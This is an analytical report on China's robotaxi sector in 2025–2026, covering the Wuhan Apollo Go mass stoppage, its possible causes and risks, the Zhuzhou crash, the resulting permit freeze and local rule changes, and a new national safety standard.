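The clearest change is the car. Hello received the first production HR1 on 24 July 2026 at Dongfeng Nissan's Huadu factory in Guangzhou, according to *哈啰首台自研Robotaxi车型量产交付* (邵, 2026). *东风日产启辰×哈啰首台Robotaxi交付，CLTC续航510公里* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the HR1 is based on the VX6, an electric SUV from Dongfeng Nissan's own brand, Venucia. The first car came less than a year after the contract was signed, which is quick, but the partners built the automated driving equipment into an existing vehicle.

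Gasgoo describes several features of the HR1 that could help in a crash like the one in Zhuzhou. The car has blind-spot sensors, 12 ultrasonic sensors for objects at close range, and two separate power supplies. It also has sensors that pick up elastic waves (vibrations) travelling through the body, which might help it detect a collision like the one the passenger reported on 28 November. But Hello announced these features in September 2025, almost three months before the crash, so they can't be evidence that it learned from Zhuzhou. Hello also hasn't published any crash or intervention rates for the new car.

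Neither 邵 nor 赵 says which permits the HR1 has in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, whether it carries paying passengers or whether it has a safety driver. Hello's cars there could be doing anything from road tests to a paid service. Chen expects cities to examine Hello's applications more carefully because the crash damaged regulators' trust.

Hello's public statements have changed only a little. When the HR1 was delivered, chief executive Yang Lei said that the second half of the robotaxi contest would be about scale and commercial efficiency, and that Hello and Venucia had designed their partnership for mass production and profit from the start. In September, after a new funding round, Li told Zhao that Hello would not blindly chase a high number of cities and would concentrate on places with mature policies and industry. Li's plan still covered more than ten cities in China by the end of 2027,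 and three to five other countries. By September, Hello had built just over 100 HR1s, about 0.2% of its original target of 50,000.

The HR1 also changes who would answer for a future crash. Hello could no longer say that Baidu supplied the finished robotaxi, because Hello developed the HR1 with its own partners. Under the draft law, however, the police would turn to the manufacturer over a traffic violation, which might be Dongfeng Nissan for a car built in its factory.

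## Why did more than 100 robotaxis stop at once in Wuhan?

So many of Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026 that they almost certainly shared a fault. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have published the cause. The limited evidence suggests a problem with the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, although one report attributes the stoppage to an order from Baidu's engineers.

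### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars presumably stopped a few minutes earlier. The cars stood on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Traffic and transport officials went to the cars with Apollo Go staff.

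Some passengers got out quickly. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that the car started jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said that the driving system had a fault, that staff would arrive in about five minutes and that the passenger should stay inside. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within seconds, blamed a "network fault", offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells this account.

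Passengers had a harder time leaving cars that stopped on expressways. A 26-year-old livestreamer told Bloomberg that his robotaxi stopped on one about 15 minutes into the ride. He made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before he reached customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he phoned the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place. He had been stuck for nearly two hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg report.

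A passenger who spoke to Jiemian also spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered while the app still showed the trip as active. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Later articles often repeat the two-hour figure, but it comes from very few accounts, and nobody has published how long a typical passenger waited.

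The emergency calls failed in different ways. One passenger pressed the SOS button repeatedly, but the system disconnected each call, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news portal ifeng. That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also mentions SOS buttons that did not work.

A traffic police officer said in a video that the car doors did open, but that some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. In *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, 王 (2026) quotes a passenger whose car stopped in the middle of an elevated road. The passenger did not dare to get out, nearly cried, and received a half-price coupon as compensation.

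Police reported no injuries. Their notice, as quoted in the press, doesn't mention collisions, but drivers posted videos of several. Futurism, citing an investigation by Wired, counts at least three crashes. In one, a driver ran into the back of a stopped robotaxi after the car ahead suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. In another, a van hit the rear of an Apollo Go car.

Apollo Go's customer service seems to have known little about what was happening. A representative told City News Service that they were unaware of any widespread malfunction and could only look into a case if given the vehicle's number. Customer service told Jiemian that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that the company had suspended the service across the city.

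### How many cars stopped

The best-supported count is "at least 100". Reuters (2026) attributes it to the traffic police officer in the video, which the Shanghai news outlet The Paper published. AP attributes "more than 100" to the police's written statement, but other reports of that statement mention only "multiple" cars. AP may have combined the officer's number with the written statement. Bloomberg still described the number as unclear.

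The lower and higher counts have weaker support. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the outage, says without naming a source that about 80 to 100 cars stopped on the Second and Third Ring Roads and other main roads. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, gives "around 200", also without a source for the number. *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* (McDee, 2026) attributes "as many as 200" to "some reports". Videos can't settle the count. In the largest sample Futurism mentions, a driver passed at least 16 stopped robotaxis in 90 minutes.

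An AI-written summary attached to Caixin's article puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If that is right and the fleet hadn't shrunk, roughly one car in ten stopped, though the share could be higher because the officer's figure was a minimum. A complete failure of a system that every car needs should have stopped every car on the road. Perhaps the fault hit only one group of servers or one version of the software, or most of the fleet was parked or charging at 9 pm.

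### What caused the stoppage

The police blamed a suspected "system failure" in their notice early on 1 April and said they were still investigating. The phrase could refer to software in the cars, Baidu's servers, the mobile network or the way these work together.

Passengers heard a narrower explanation that night. A customer service agent told one of them about a "network fault", and an automated voice told another about a "network issue". These accounts agree, but both may have drawn on the same script. The on-screen message about a fault in the driving system is weak evidence of the cause, because the car may display it after any unexpected stop.

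The most detailed explanation comes from 数智研究社, which says the cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a minimal-risk response that made them stop where they were. It states this as fact but doesn't say how it was established. Just after the outage, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that when many cars stop simultaneously, a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend is more likely than a failure of the automated driving software. An industry insider told The Paper that an unexpected event had probably set off a safety self-check. These accounts could all describe parts of one sequence, in which the link fails, the self-check detects the failure and the car stops.

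At least some of the cars could still communicate, because some SOS calls got through. The car on the Third Ring Road could also still drive, since it moved off the carriageway after the SOS system responded. A fault in Baidu's servers, or in one of several data channels, fits these details better than a total loss of mobile signal.

Carscoops, citing an unnamed source, reports instead that Baidu's engineers sent a command telling the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. If so, the link was working well enough to deliver the command. This would explain why the cars stopped together and why some passengers could still call for help. It is harder to reconcile with the "network fault", unless customer service didn't know about the command. Carscoops's explanation is the weakest because it comes from one anonymous source, about a month after the event, and the other press accounts don't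 repeat it. It could still be partly right if the engineers noticed a network problem and then ordered the cars to stop and record it.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the cars stopped because they lost the link, they need to be able to reach a safe place without it. If engineers stopped them, Baidu should limit who can send a command to a whole fleet and try each command on a few cars first. Baidu's server logs should show which explanation is right, because they would contain any such command and the time each car lost contact.

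Nobody has published those records. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said an investigation into the root cause had begun and the authorities would publish the findings. Consumer Daily reported that, by 5 September, Apollo Go had disclosed neither the specific trigger nor the repairs. The cause was still not public in late November. 潮涌AI's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the business site Huxiu dated 27 November, discusses the outage and the service's gradual return without giving a cause. It also notes that Baidu left Wuhan out of the robotaxi updates in its third-quarter results.

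Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app on 18 August. According to Consumer Daily, the notice now describes the technology as still in testing and validation, and lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks that users accept. The list is much too broad to explain the March outage.

### How a minimal-risk response can create danger

A minimal-risk response starts when the automated driving system detects a serious problem, such as a failed sensor or a lost signal from the control centre. The system checks what still works and chooses a manoeuvre. If it can still detect the road, steer and brake, it can wait for a gap, change lanes and stop on the shoulder. If it can no longer detect the road, braking in its lane may be its best option. It then switches on the hazard lights, alerts the control centre and waits.

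Engineers call the state that the car should reach a "minimal risk condition". Smith, a legal scholar who rode in robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, writes in *Comparing Robotaxis* that the model example has always been a stop on the shoulder or somewhere else outside an active lane, although he thinks the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused". The cars in the fast lane stopped, but they were still in an active lane. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

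Smith also noticed that when an Apollo Go car in Wuhan needed help, a remote driver took over the steering, brakes and accelerator. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its remote staff only advise the car. On one ride, Smith's Apollo Go car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, he suspected, a remote driver freed it. He did not know what the car would do if no remote driver responded. He argued that if the car would be left waiting in an unreasonably dangerous position, Level 3 might be a more accurate label than Level 4.

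The outage may have revealed the answer to his question. If the cars lost their link and could not pull over without a remote driver, they were stuck in live traffic with no way to get remote help. But Baidu may have changed the system since Smith's rides, and it hasn't said what the cars could do by themselves in March 2026.

A car stopped in a live lane is dangerous because drivers may see it too late to brake. Smith mentions Wuhan expressways with a limit of 80 km/h. A driver at that speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 33 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 35 metres, so the driver needs to see the obstacle nearly 70 metres ahead. If a van blocks the view and swerves away when the stopped robotaxi is only 40 metres ahead, the driver has less than 7 metres left to brake and hits the robotaxi at about 72 km/h. The speeds in the Wuhan collisions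 are unknown, but the driver who crashed after the car ahead changed lanes described this kind of situation.

The passenger must then either stay in a car that another vehicle may hit from behind or walk across an expressway at night.

Stopping in the lane can still be right, because a car whose sensors have failed could hit someone while changing lanes, and an elevated road may have no shoulder. But a car that has only lost contact with its control centre still has working sensors, so it should usually be able to drive on to a safer place. China's later safety standard has a rule for this case.

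### One fault and 100 rescues

The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr saw common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many cars at the same time, as the main lesson of Wuhan. It argued that stopping immediately may be the correct response for one car, but that dozens of cars stopping together endanger traffic across a city (*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 2026).

An average can easily hide this risk. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour because of a fault of its own. All the cars also depend on one data link, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in that hour.

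| | Faults in single cars | Failure of the shared link |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected stops per hour | 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 | 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 |
| Average time between failures | 10 hours | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) |
| Cars to rescue each time | 1 | 100 |

The link raises the expected number of stops by a tenth, from 0.10 to 0.11 per hour, so an operator that tracked only the average might think the link hardly mattered.

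Rescue crews can handle scattered stops more easily than simultaneous ones. If the operator has five crews and each needs half an hour to move a car, they can easily handle one stop every ten hours. But when the link fails and 100 cars stop at once, each crew has to move 20 cars, and the last passenger waits ten hours. Clearing the roads within two hours would take 25 crews, most of whom would have almost nothing to do in the 14 months between failures.

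Phone lines have the same problem, because a customer service desk that normally handles calls from one stranded passenger at a time can't answer 100 at once. This might explain why one passenger in Wuhan got through on the SOS button within seconds while others tried for half an hour. The button may also have relied partly on the connection that had failed, in which case the fault that stopped the cars also cut passengers off from help.

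The example also shows why coincidence is a poor explanation for Wuhan. With these numbers, separate faults would stop three or more cars in the same hour only about once every nine months, and would practically never stop 100.

An operator could reduce the danger by dividing the fleet into four groups of 25 cars, each with its own link. A link would fail about every three and a half months, and the expected number of stops would stay the same. But each failure would strand only 25 cars, which five crews could clear in two and a half hours. Alternatively, the operator could add a second link for the whole fleet. If that link were equally reliable and independent of the first, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

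Real backups are rarely that independent, because two links may run through the same data centre and one faulty software update can reach every group. Maps are also shared. Consumer Daily reported that Apollo Go suspended operations in August 2024 because of a map fault, a month after several of its cars stalled in Wuhan and held up traffic. An autonomous driving analyst told Jiemian that operators should reassess their backups in the cars, the backend platforms and the communication links.

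Cars that can pull over by themselves are probably the most dependable protection. The shared link could still fail and leave 100 passengers needing another ride, but far fewer of them would be stranded in moving traffic.

### The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis had stopped in a similar way in San Francisco in December 2025, a little over three months before the Wuhan outage. A large power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city, and the robotaxis blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls this probably the closest parallel to Wuhan.

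She puts Waymo's fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, but Insurance Journal reports only that "a number of" them stalled, so it is unclear which city had more stranded cars. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) describes the San Francisco outage as the less dramatic of the two.

The San Francisco failure began when the city's traffic lights lost power, which affected human drivers too. In Wuhan no comparable outside event is known, and other traffic kept moving around the robotaxis. Tech Brew treats such incidents as evidence that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis vulnerable. That fits the lost-link explanation for Wuhan better than it fits the power failure in San Francisco.

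The insider who spoke to The Paper used the comparison to defend Apollo Go, saying that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had also stopped where they were under a minimal-risk response, which local rules require of Level 4 cars. The defence is weak because requiring a car to reach a safe condition doesn't make every stopping place safe. A car that stops at a dark junction faces a different danger from one that stops in the fast lane of an expressway.

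In both cities, public employees did some of the operator's rescue work. Wuhan police arranged for someone to drive the livestreamer's car off the expressway. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police and other emergency workers were having to move robotaxis. She said they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and that the city could not sustain this. Waymo has since sent its cars a software update.

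## What did regulators do, and which event moved them?

No Chinese ministry is known to have restricted robotaxis in the 115 days between the Zhuzhou crash and the Wuhan outage. Two weeks after the outage, three ministries ordered nationwide safety reviews, and by the end of April they had reportedly stopped new Level 4 permits. The outage therefore almost certainly prompted these measures. The Zhuzhou crash may have made officials less patient, but there is little evidence of this.

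### The response to Zhuzhou

The crash alarmed the industry before any national regulator responded publicly. Three days after the crash, Caixin reported that it had revived fears of tighter rules just as the sector was recovering from a long regulatory lull.

According to the AI-written summary attached to that article, the authorities asked all robotaxi operators to report on the safety of their systems. Such a report would cover how the cars detect people and brake. Another passage in the summary instead describes a demand for "incident response reports", which would cover what a company does after a crash. Neither passage identifies the authorities as city, provincial or national officials.

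Nobody else appears to have reported the request, including Zhang and Zhou and Lin, who covered the aftermath in some detail. The request is plausible, because asking companies for reports is an easy first step that officials can take without publishing an order. But the summary contains other errors, so the request remains unconfirmed.

If officials did make it, it didn't slow the sector's expansion. On 7 January 2026, a month after the crash, three Shanghai departments issued a plan, *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划*, to use Level 4 vehicles at scale by 2027. They wanted automated taxis, buses and other vehicles to carry more than 6 million passengers. The city's paid demonstration services completed only about 556,000 orders in 2025. In February the Shanghai Municipal Government promised further support in its new five-year plan.

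Apollo Go, the largest operator, was also growing. It passed 350,000 rides in its busiest week in March, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). The only known restrictions after the crash were in Zhuzhou and in Liyang, where Hello also stopped its service.

### The ministries' meeting of 14 April

On 14 April 2026, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport held a joint meeting on automated vehicle testing. They told local authorities to review their own programmes and to identify and correct the main problems, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service. They also asked for closer supervision of the whole testing process and a better emergency response. For the longer term, they promised evaluations at national, local and company level to judge how mature and safe the technology is.

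Either event could have prompted the request for a better emergency response. In Wuhan, passengers waited on expressways and the police had to find someone to move a car. In Zhuzhou, bystanders helped lift a robotaxi off a trapped person.

The ministries did not publicly name either event. The Hunan government's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), a reprint of the central government's English announcement, refers to "recent safety events". The plural is the best official hint that regulators had Zhuzhou in mind as well as Wuhan, but it is weak evidence because Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so the translator may have chosen the plural. The ministries could also have meant other incidents. The policy research firm Trivium China gave the Wuhan outage as the context for the meeting in *Regulators tighten up autonomous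 driving pilots* (2026).

Apollo Go also had problems outside Wuhan. Users in Dongguan, Guangdong province, complained that its cars had disappeared. Hu Minghe wrote in May for Bamboo Works, a news site about Chinese companies, that Apollo Go was reportedly holding safety drills and inspecting vehicles there before a gradual restart.

### The permit freeze

On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Its unnamed sources were not authorised to speak publicly. The freeze barred companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities, according to the report, which The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The sources did not know how long the freeze would last. They said the outage had "alarmed authorities" and that the ministries had invited officials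 from cities with robotaxis or other pilots to the April meeting.

Most existing services could continue. Pony.ai said its robotaxis were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide also reported normal service across more than 1,000 square kilometres in China, according to the Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Neither company confirmed or denied the freeze in these replies. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan remained suspended while local authorities investigated the outage.

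No ministry appears to have confirmed the freeze since. The three ministries did not respond to questions from Bloomberg or Reuters, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. On 27 July Guo Shougang, who heads the MIIT department that took part in the April meeting, told journalists that authorities across China had issued more than 20,000 test and demonstration permits. He called product safety the first task, but a long account of his remarks, *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张* (陈, 2026), does not mention a freeze or a review.

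Even so, the freeze was very probably real. In late May, Caixin referred to a "regulatory pause". According to the AI-written summary of that article, WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, warned against blanket crackdowns, recommended safety rules like those in aviation, and expected the restrictions to be short-lived. He would have had little reason to argue against restrictions that did not exist. Bloomberg's sources later described how the freeze ended.

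Cities issue the permits, so central officials could have told city officials to wait without publishing an order, at the April meeting or soon afterwards. This is a guess, but it would explain why there is no public text and no exact starting date.

### How fleets could grow during the freeze

A ban on adding cars seems hard to reconcile with the growth of the fleets. Caixin reported on 28 May that Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of robotaxis in 2026 and kept their expansion targets. According to the summary, WeRide had about 1,000 cars in China at the end of April, roughly 200 more than in late March. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 on 24 May, about 250 more than two months earlier.

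Nearly all of WeRide's increase must have come before Bloomberg reported the freeze, which makes the increase easy to explain. The freeze may have begun a little before the report, but probably not early enough to cover the whole period.

Pony.ai's increase is harder to explain, because its fleet apparently grew faster during the freeze than before it. If the company added cars at a steady rate between late March and 24 May, about 100 of the 250 arrived after 29 April. It then added as many as 275 more in just over five weeks, reaching 1,975 by 30 June, before any reported easing.

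There are several ways to reconcile these numbers with a ban:

- Pony.ai may have counted cars that the factory had delivered but that had no permit to carry passengers yet.
- It may have held permits from before the freeze for cars that it put on the road later. Shanghai, for example, lets companies with the required record apply for a whole batch of cars.
- Some of the new cars may have gone abroad. Caixin's summary describes WeRide's figure as domestic but doesn't specify this for Pony.ai's.
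- Some cities may have continued to approve cars for companies with good records.

The first two explanations seem most likely because they don't require any city to have ignored the ministries. Monthly counts of the temporary plates each city issued would help settle the question. Guo's total of 20,000 is too broad for this because it covers every year and many kinds of vehicle.

The freeze probably hurt companies that wanted to enter new cities more than those adding cars in cities where they already operated. Pony.ai, which already had services in the four largest cities, raised its 2026 fleet target from 3,000 cars to 3,500. Its finance chief said it would concentrate on the largest cities before moving to smaller ones, according to the same summary.

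### Shenzhen's revision and other local rules

Cities kept preparing for more automated vehicles during the freeze. On 6 May Chongqing published rules for testing vehicles at Level 3 and above on motorways, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*. Their stated aims include speeding up commercialisation and controlling potential risks.

On 25 May, Shenzhen went further and passed the first major revision of its regulation on automated vehicles. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes the original regulation as China's earliest local law on the subject. The revision, which took effect on 1 July, opened the way for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg wrote that the city had lowered the barriers to entry and would explore opening its whole area to robotaxis. In June, Shenzhen said it would let companies test and demonstrate fully driverless vehicles on public roads,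 according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

Shenzhen also drafted changes to its more detailed testing rules, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*. Under the draft, the city would support its districts in recognising each other's test results, encourage companies to operate across district borders, and support opening entire areas to testing where conditions allow. This could help a company that has tested its cars in one district and wants to carry passengers into the next.

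None of this necessarily broke the freeze, because a city can change the conditions for a permit without issuing one. Shenzhen had probably started work on its regulation well before the outage, but it could have postponed the vote. Its decision to go ahead suggests that local officials expected the freeze to be temporary, or at least did not see it as a change in the government's long-term policy.

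### How the freeze eased

The ministries' review of the industry ended in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits. This also comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of automated driving software, for trials in Shenzhen.

Momenta announced its approval on 21 July. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reports that it covers road testing, the earliest stage. Even if the freeze began the day after the outage, it had lasted less than four months by 21 July.

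The ride-hailing company CaoCao is a less certain example of the easing. According to Monika's *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (2026), it began testing robotaxis without safety drivers in Hangzhou's Binjiang district on 27 July, with rides limited to requests from designated stations. But OECD's *CaoCao Inc. Begins Unmanned Robotaxi Road Testing in Hangzhou* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor dated 1 April, describes the approval as already granted, so CaoCao may have started in July under an older permit. The freeze reportedly covered new test projects and could have delayed the start, but the company may just have needed time to prepare.

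#### Apollo Go's return to Wuhan

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan slowly. From early July, residents posted videos of its cars on the streets, some with safety drivers. By 3 August users could book rides again in the city's economic development zone and in the Caidian and Hanyang districts, ifeng reported. The citywide suspension had lasted about four months.

The restart was only partial. The Chinese financial technology news site FintecDaily reported in early September that the service ran mainly in outlying areas with simpler roads and avoided the busiest parts of the city. One user easily got a ride in the development zone, while others in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it. Before the outage, Apollo Go's operating area in Wuhan had covered 3,000 square kilometres.

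This return shows that regulators did not make Baidu explain the outage publicly before it resumed service. Officials may have received a full explanation privately, but passengers had no way to check whether Baidu had fixed the fault.

#### Xpeng's permit in Guangzhou

The carmaker Xpeng's permit in Guangzhou is stronger evidence that cities had resumed approvals, because it covers a later stage than road testing. On 26 October Xpeng said it could run demonstration operations throughout Guangzhou. The permit allows the company to carry paying passengers and is widely seen as the last major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

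At first, passengers needed an invitation code (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). Xpeng's permit covered the whole city, but the company planned to extend the service area gradually.

### The position in December 2026

By December, companies could enter new cities again. On 30 November Pony.ai received road-testing permits in Changsha, the capital of Hunan and a neighbour of Zhuzhou. It had also begun deploying robotaxis in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, part of the southern city of Zhuhai, according to *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026).

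When Bloomberg reported the freeze, Pony.ai said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. The Changsha permits came seven months later. It is unclear whether the freeze delayed them, because Pony.ai's statement gave no target date.

The permits also suggest that the Zhuzhou crash did not turn officials in Hunan against robotaxis in general. But Pony.ai is more experienced than Hello, and a road-testing permit does not allow it to carry the public, so Changsha's decision is weak evidence of whether Zhuzhou would let Hello return.

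No ministry has announced a formal end to the freeze, so some cities may still be holding back permits. National policy now combines expansion with closer supervision. In September, MIIT and eight other government bodies published a plan to have cars with automated driving functions in use at scale by 2030. At a press conference on 11 September, Guo promised to put safety first and proceed cautiously with the national pilots. 崔 (2026), in *工信部：稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点* for Science and Technology Daily, reports that Guo also described plans for better safety testing and a national platform for monitoring vehicles.

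### Was it Wuhan, Zhuzhou or both?

Every detailed account of the freeze names Wuhan as the trigger. The scope of the measures also fits this explanation. Hello had run only 20 to 30 cars a day in Zhuzhou, so stopping that service dealt with the immediate risk. Apollo Go had hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities, so after the Wuhan outage, officials in other cities had good reason to ask whether the same thing could happen on their roads.

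According to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), another AI-written summary, the outage led the authorities to propose the draft road safety law of August 2026. This overstates the connection, because the Ministry of Public Security had already included an article on automated driving in a draft revision in 2021. The outage may have made the reform more urgent, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

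| Measure | Evidence of a link to Zhuzhou | Evidence of a link to Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Request for safety reports, December 2025 | Caixin's AI-written summary | None, since it came before the outage |
| Local self-reviews, April 2026 | The plural "events" in an official translation | Timing and Bloomberg's sources |
| Permit freeze, reported 29 April 2026 | None | Bloomberg's sources |
| Draft road safety law, August 2026 | None | OECD's AI-written summary |

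Zhuzhou could still have influenced the decision. The officials who met in April presumably knew that a robotaxi had seriously injured two people four months earlier. A second major incident can look like part of a pattern even if it has a different cause. The car in Zhuzhou was also very likely a Baidu model. If regulators knew that, they may have seen the Wuhan outage as the second serious problem with Baidu's technology in four months. Nothing published shows that they made this connection.

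Zhou and Lin had expected the findings on the Zhuzhou crash to influence how regulators thought about data disclosure, remote control and responsibility for failures. No findings have appeared, so none of the later measures can be traced to them.

The Wuhan outage probably influenced regulators more than the Zhuzhou crash did. Nearly four months passed after Zhuzhou without a known national restriction, and it is hard to see why a freeze would have come in April without the outage. The ministries probably would have acted after Wuhan even if the Zhuzhou crash had never happened, because regulators had paused permits once before, in 2024, when no robotaxi in China was publicly known to have seriously injured anyone.

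### Jobs and competition with the United States

#### The 2024 pause

The earlier pause had more to do with jobs. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go's robotaxis because they feared taxi drivers would lose work. Late that year, regulators stopped approvals for several months to calm the public, then resumed issuing permits in early 2025, according to Bloomberg.

According to Caixin's summary, a "policy cooling-off period" began in mid-2024, during a public debate about robotaxis displacing drivers. The dates may describe two stages of the same policy, with cities becoming reluctant to issue permits in the summer and a broader halt following later. Safety concerns may also have played a part, since an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan in July 2024 and a map fault interrupted the service in August.

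#### Did fear of job losses cause the 2026 freeze?

Bloomberg wrote in April 2026 that Beijing was still weighing safety and public anger over AI-related job losses against its wish to develop the technology. Officials who worried about more protests would have had a reason to welcome a pause, and safety would have given them a less controversial explanation for it.

But the freeze was poorly suited to protecting drivers. Existing robotaxis could keep carrying passengers, and Pony.ai's fleet kept growing. The ministries asked cities for safety reviews, and no reported measure from April limited rides, controlled fares or compensated drivers. Permits resumed after the safety review, although nothing suggests that drivers had become less worried about their jobs. Fear of unrest may have made officials act faster or more broadly, but safety concerns explain the form of the 2026 freeze much better.

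#### Did competition shorten it?

Competition with the United States may help explain why the freeze was short. Bloomberg interpreted the return of permits as a sign that the government was again prioritizing advanced technology in its contest with the US. Chinese operators compete abroad with Waymo, and a long halt at home would have slowed their development. Competition can't explain why the freeze began, because it gave the government a reason to keep the industry growing.

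A simpler explanation is that the review finished and regulators resumed permits because they were satisfied. Both explanations fit the timing. Publishing the review would help to distinguish them by showing what problems the cities found and whether companies had to correct them before receiving new permits. Without it, the best evidence of political pressure is that permits resumed while the cause of the outage was still secret. Even this is ambiguous, because regulators may know much more than they have published.

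### Hu Minghe's argument

Hu wrote the Bamboo Works article during the freeze, when nobody knew how long it would last. Hu claimed that two recent incidents were shifting the focus of China's robotaxi story from ride volume, city coverage and vehicle cost to safety. In Hu's view, the sector was supposed to be entering an era of scale but was getting "a safety audit" instead. Hu treated Wuhan as the main event and Zhuzhou as an earlier warning.

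Hu distinguished the safety of a vehicle from the safety of a system. A single robotaxi failure means the company has a faulty product, but 100 robotaxis stopping in traffic starts to resemble a breakdown in a city's infrastructure. Hu therefore expected operators to compete on whether their fleets stay safe and recover quickly when something goes wrong, so the winners might not be the companies with the most rides, the most cities or the cheapest cars.

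Hu also thought public trust would push companies in this direction. Passengers may accept a slow or awkward ride if it is cheap, but they react strongly when a car strands them or puts them in danger. The complaints about unanswered calls in Wuhan support this. But people in Dongguan complained that Apollo Go had gone, which suggests that some passengers still wanted the service after the outage.

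The argument is convincing about what regulators did that spring. For a few months they asked cities to look for safety problems and reportedly stopped companies from expanding to new places. The argument is weaker on the Zhuzhou crash's role. Hu's only evidence is that two people were hospitalized and a local service was suspended, and Hu links the pause in permits to the Wuhan outage.

The concern with safety was also older than the word "shift" suggests. In April 2025 MIIT summoned about 60 representatives of car companies after a Xiaomi electric car crashed with its driver-assistance system switched on, killing three people. The ministry ordered carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do, according to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). That case involved privately owned cars that needed a driver, but the same ministry oversees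 the makers of robotaxis.

MIIT was also working on its safety standard for automated driving systems before the outage. The public consultation on the draft closed on 13 April, the day before the ministries met, according to the *China* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Such consultations normally last at least 60 days, so this one probably opened in February.

Hu expected the pause to set the robotaxi programme back "perhaps by up to a year or more". But permits returned within about three months of Bloomberg's report, and Pony.ai had meanwhile raised its fleet target. Xpeng's plans for its new service in Guangzhou also seem closer to the priorities of 2025 than to those Hu predicted. In October the company said it would use the service to collect data on vehicle use, dispatch efficiency, ride costs and fleet management.

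## What does China's new safety standard require?

MIIT had already published a draft of its safety standard when Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan. The final version, announced on 4 August 2026, requires a Level 4 car to move to a safe place when it cannot continue. According to one account of the June draft, this includes a car that has lost its data link. This would address the most dangerous part of the Wuhan outage, but it does little about how an operator rescues 100 cars at once. The standard does not take effect until July 2027.

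### Number, scope and dates

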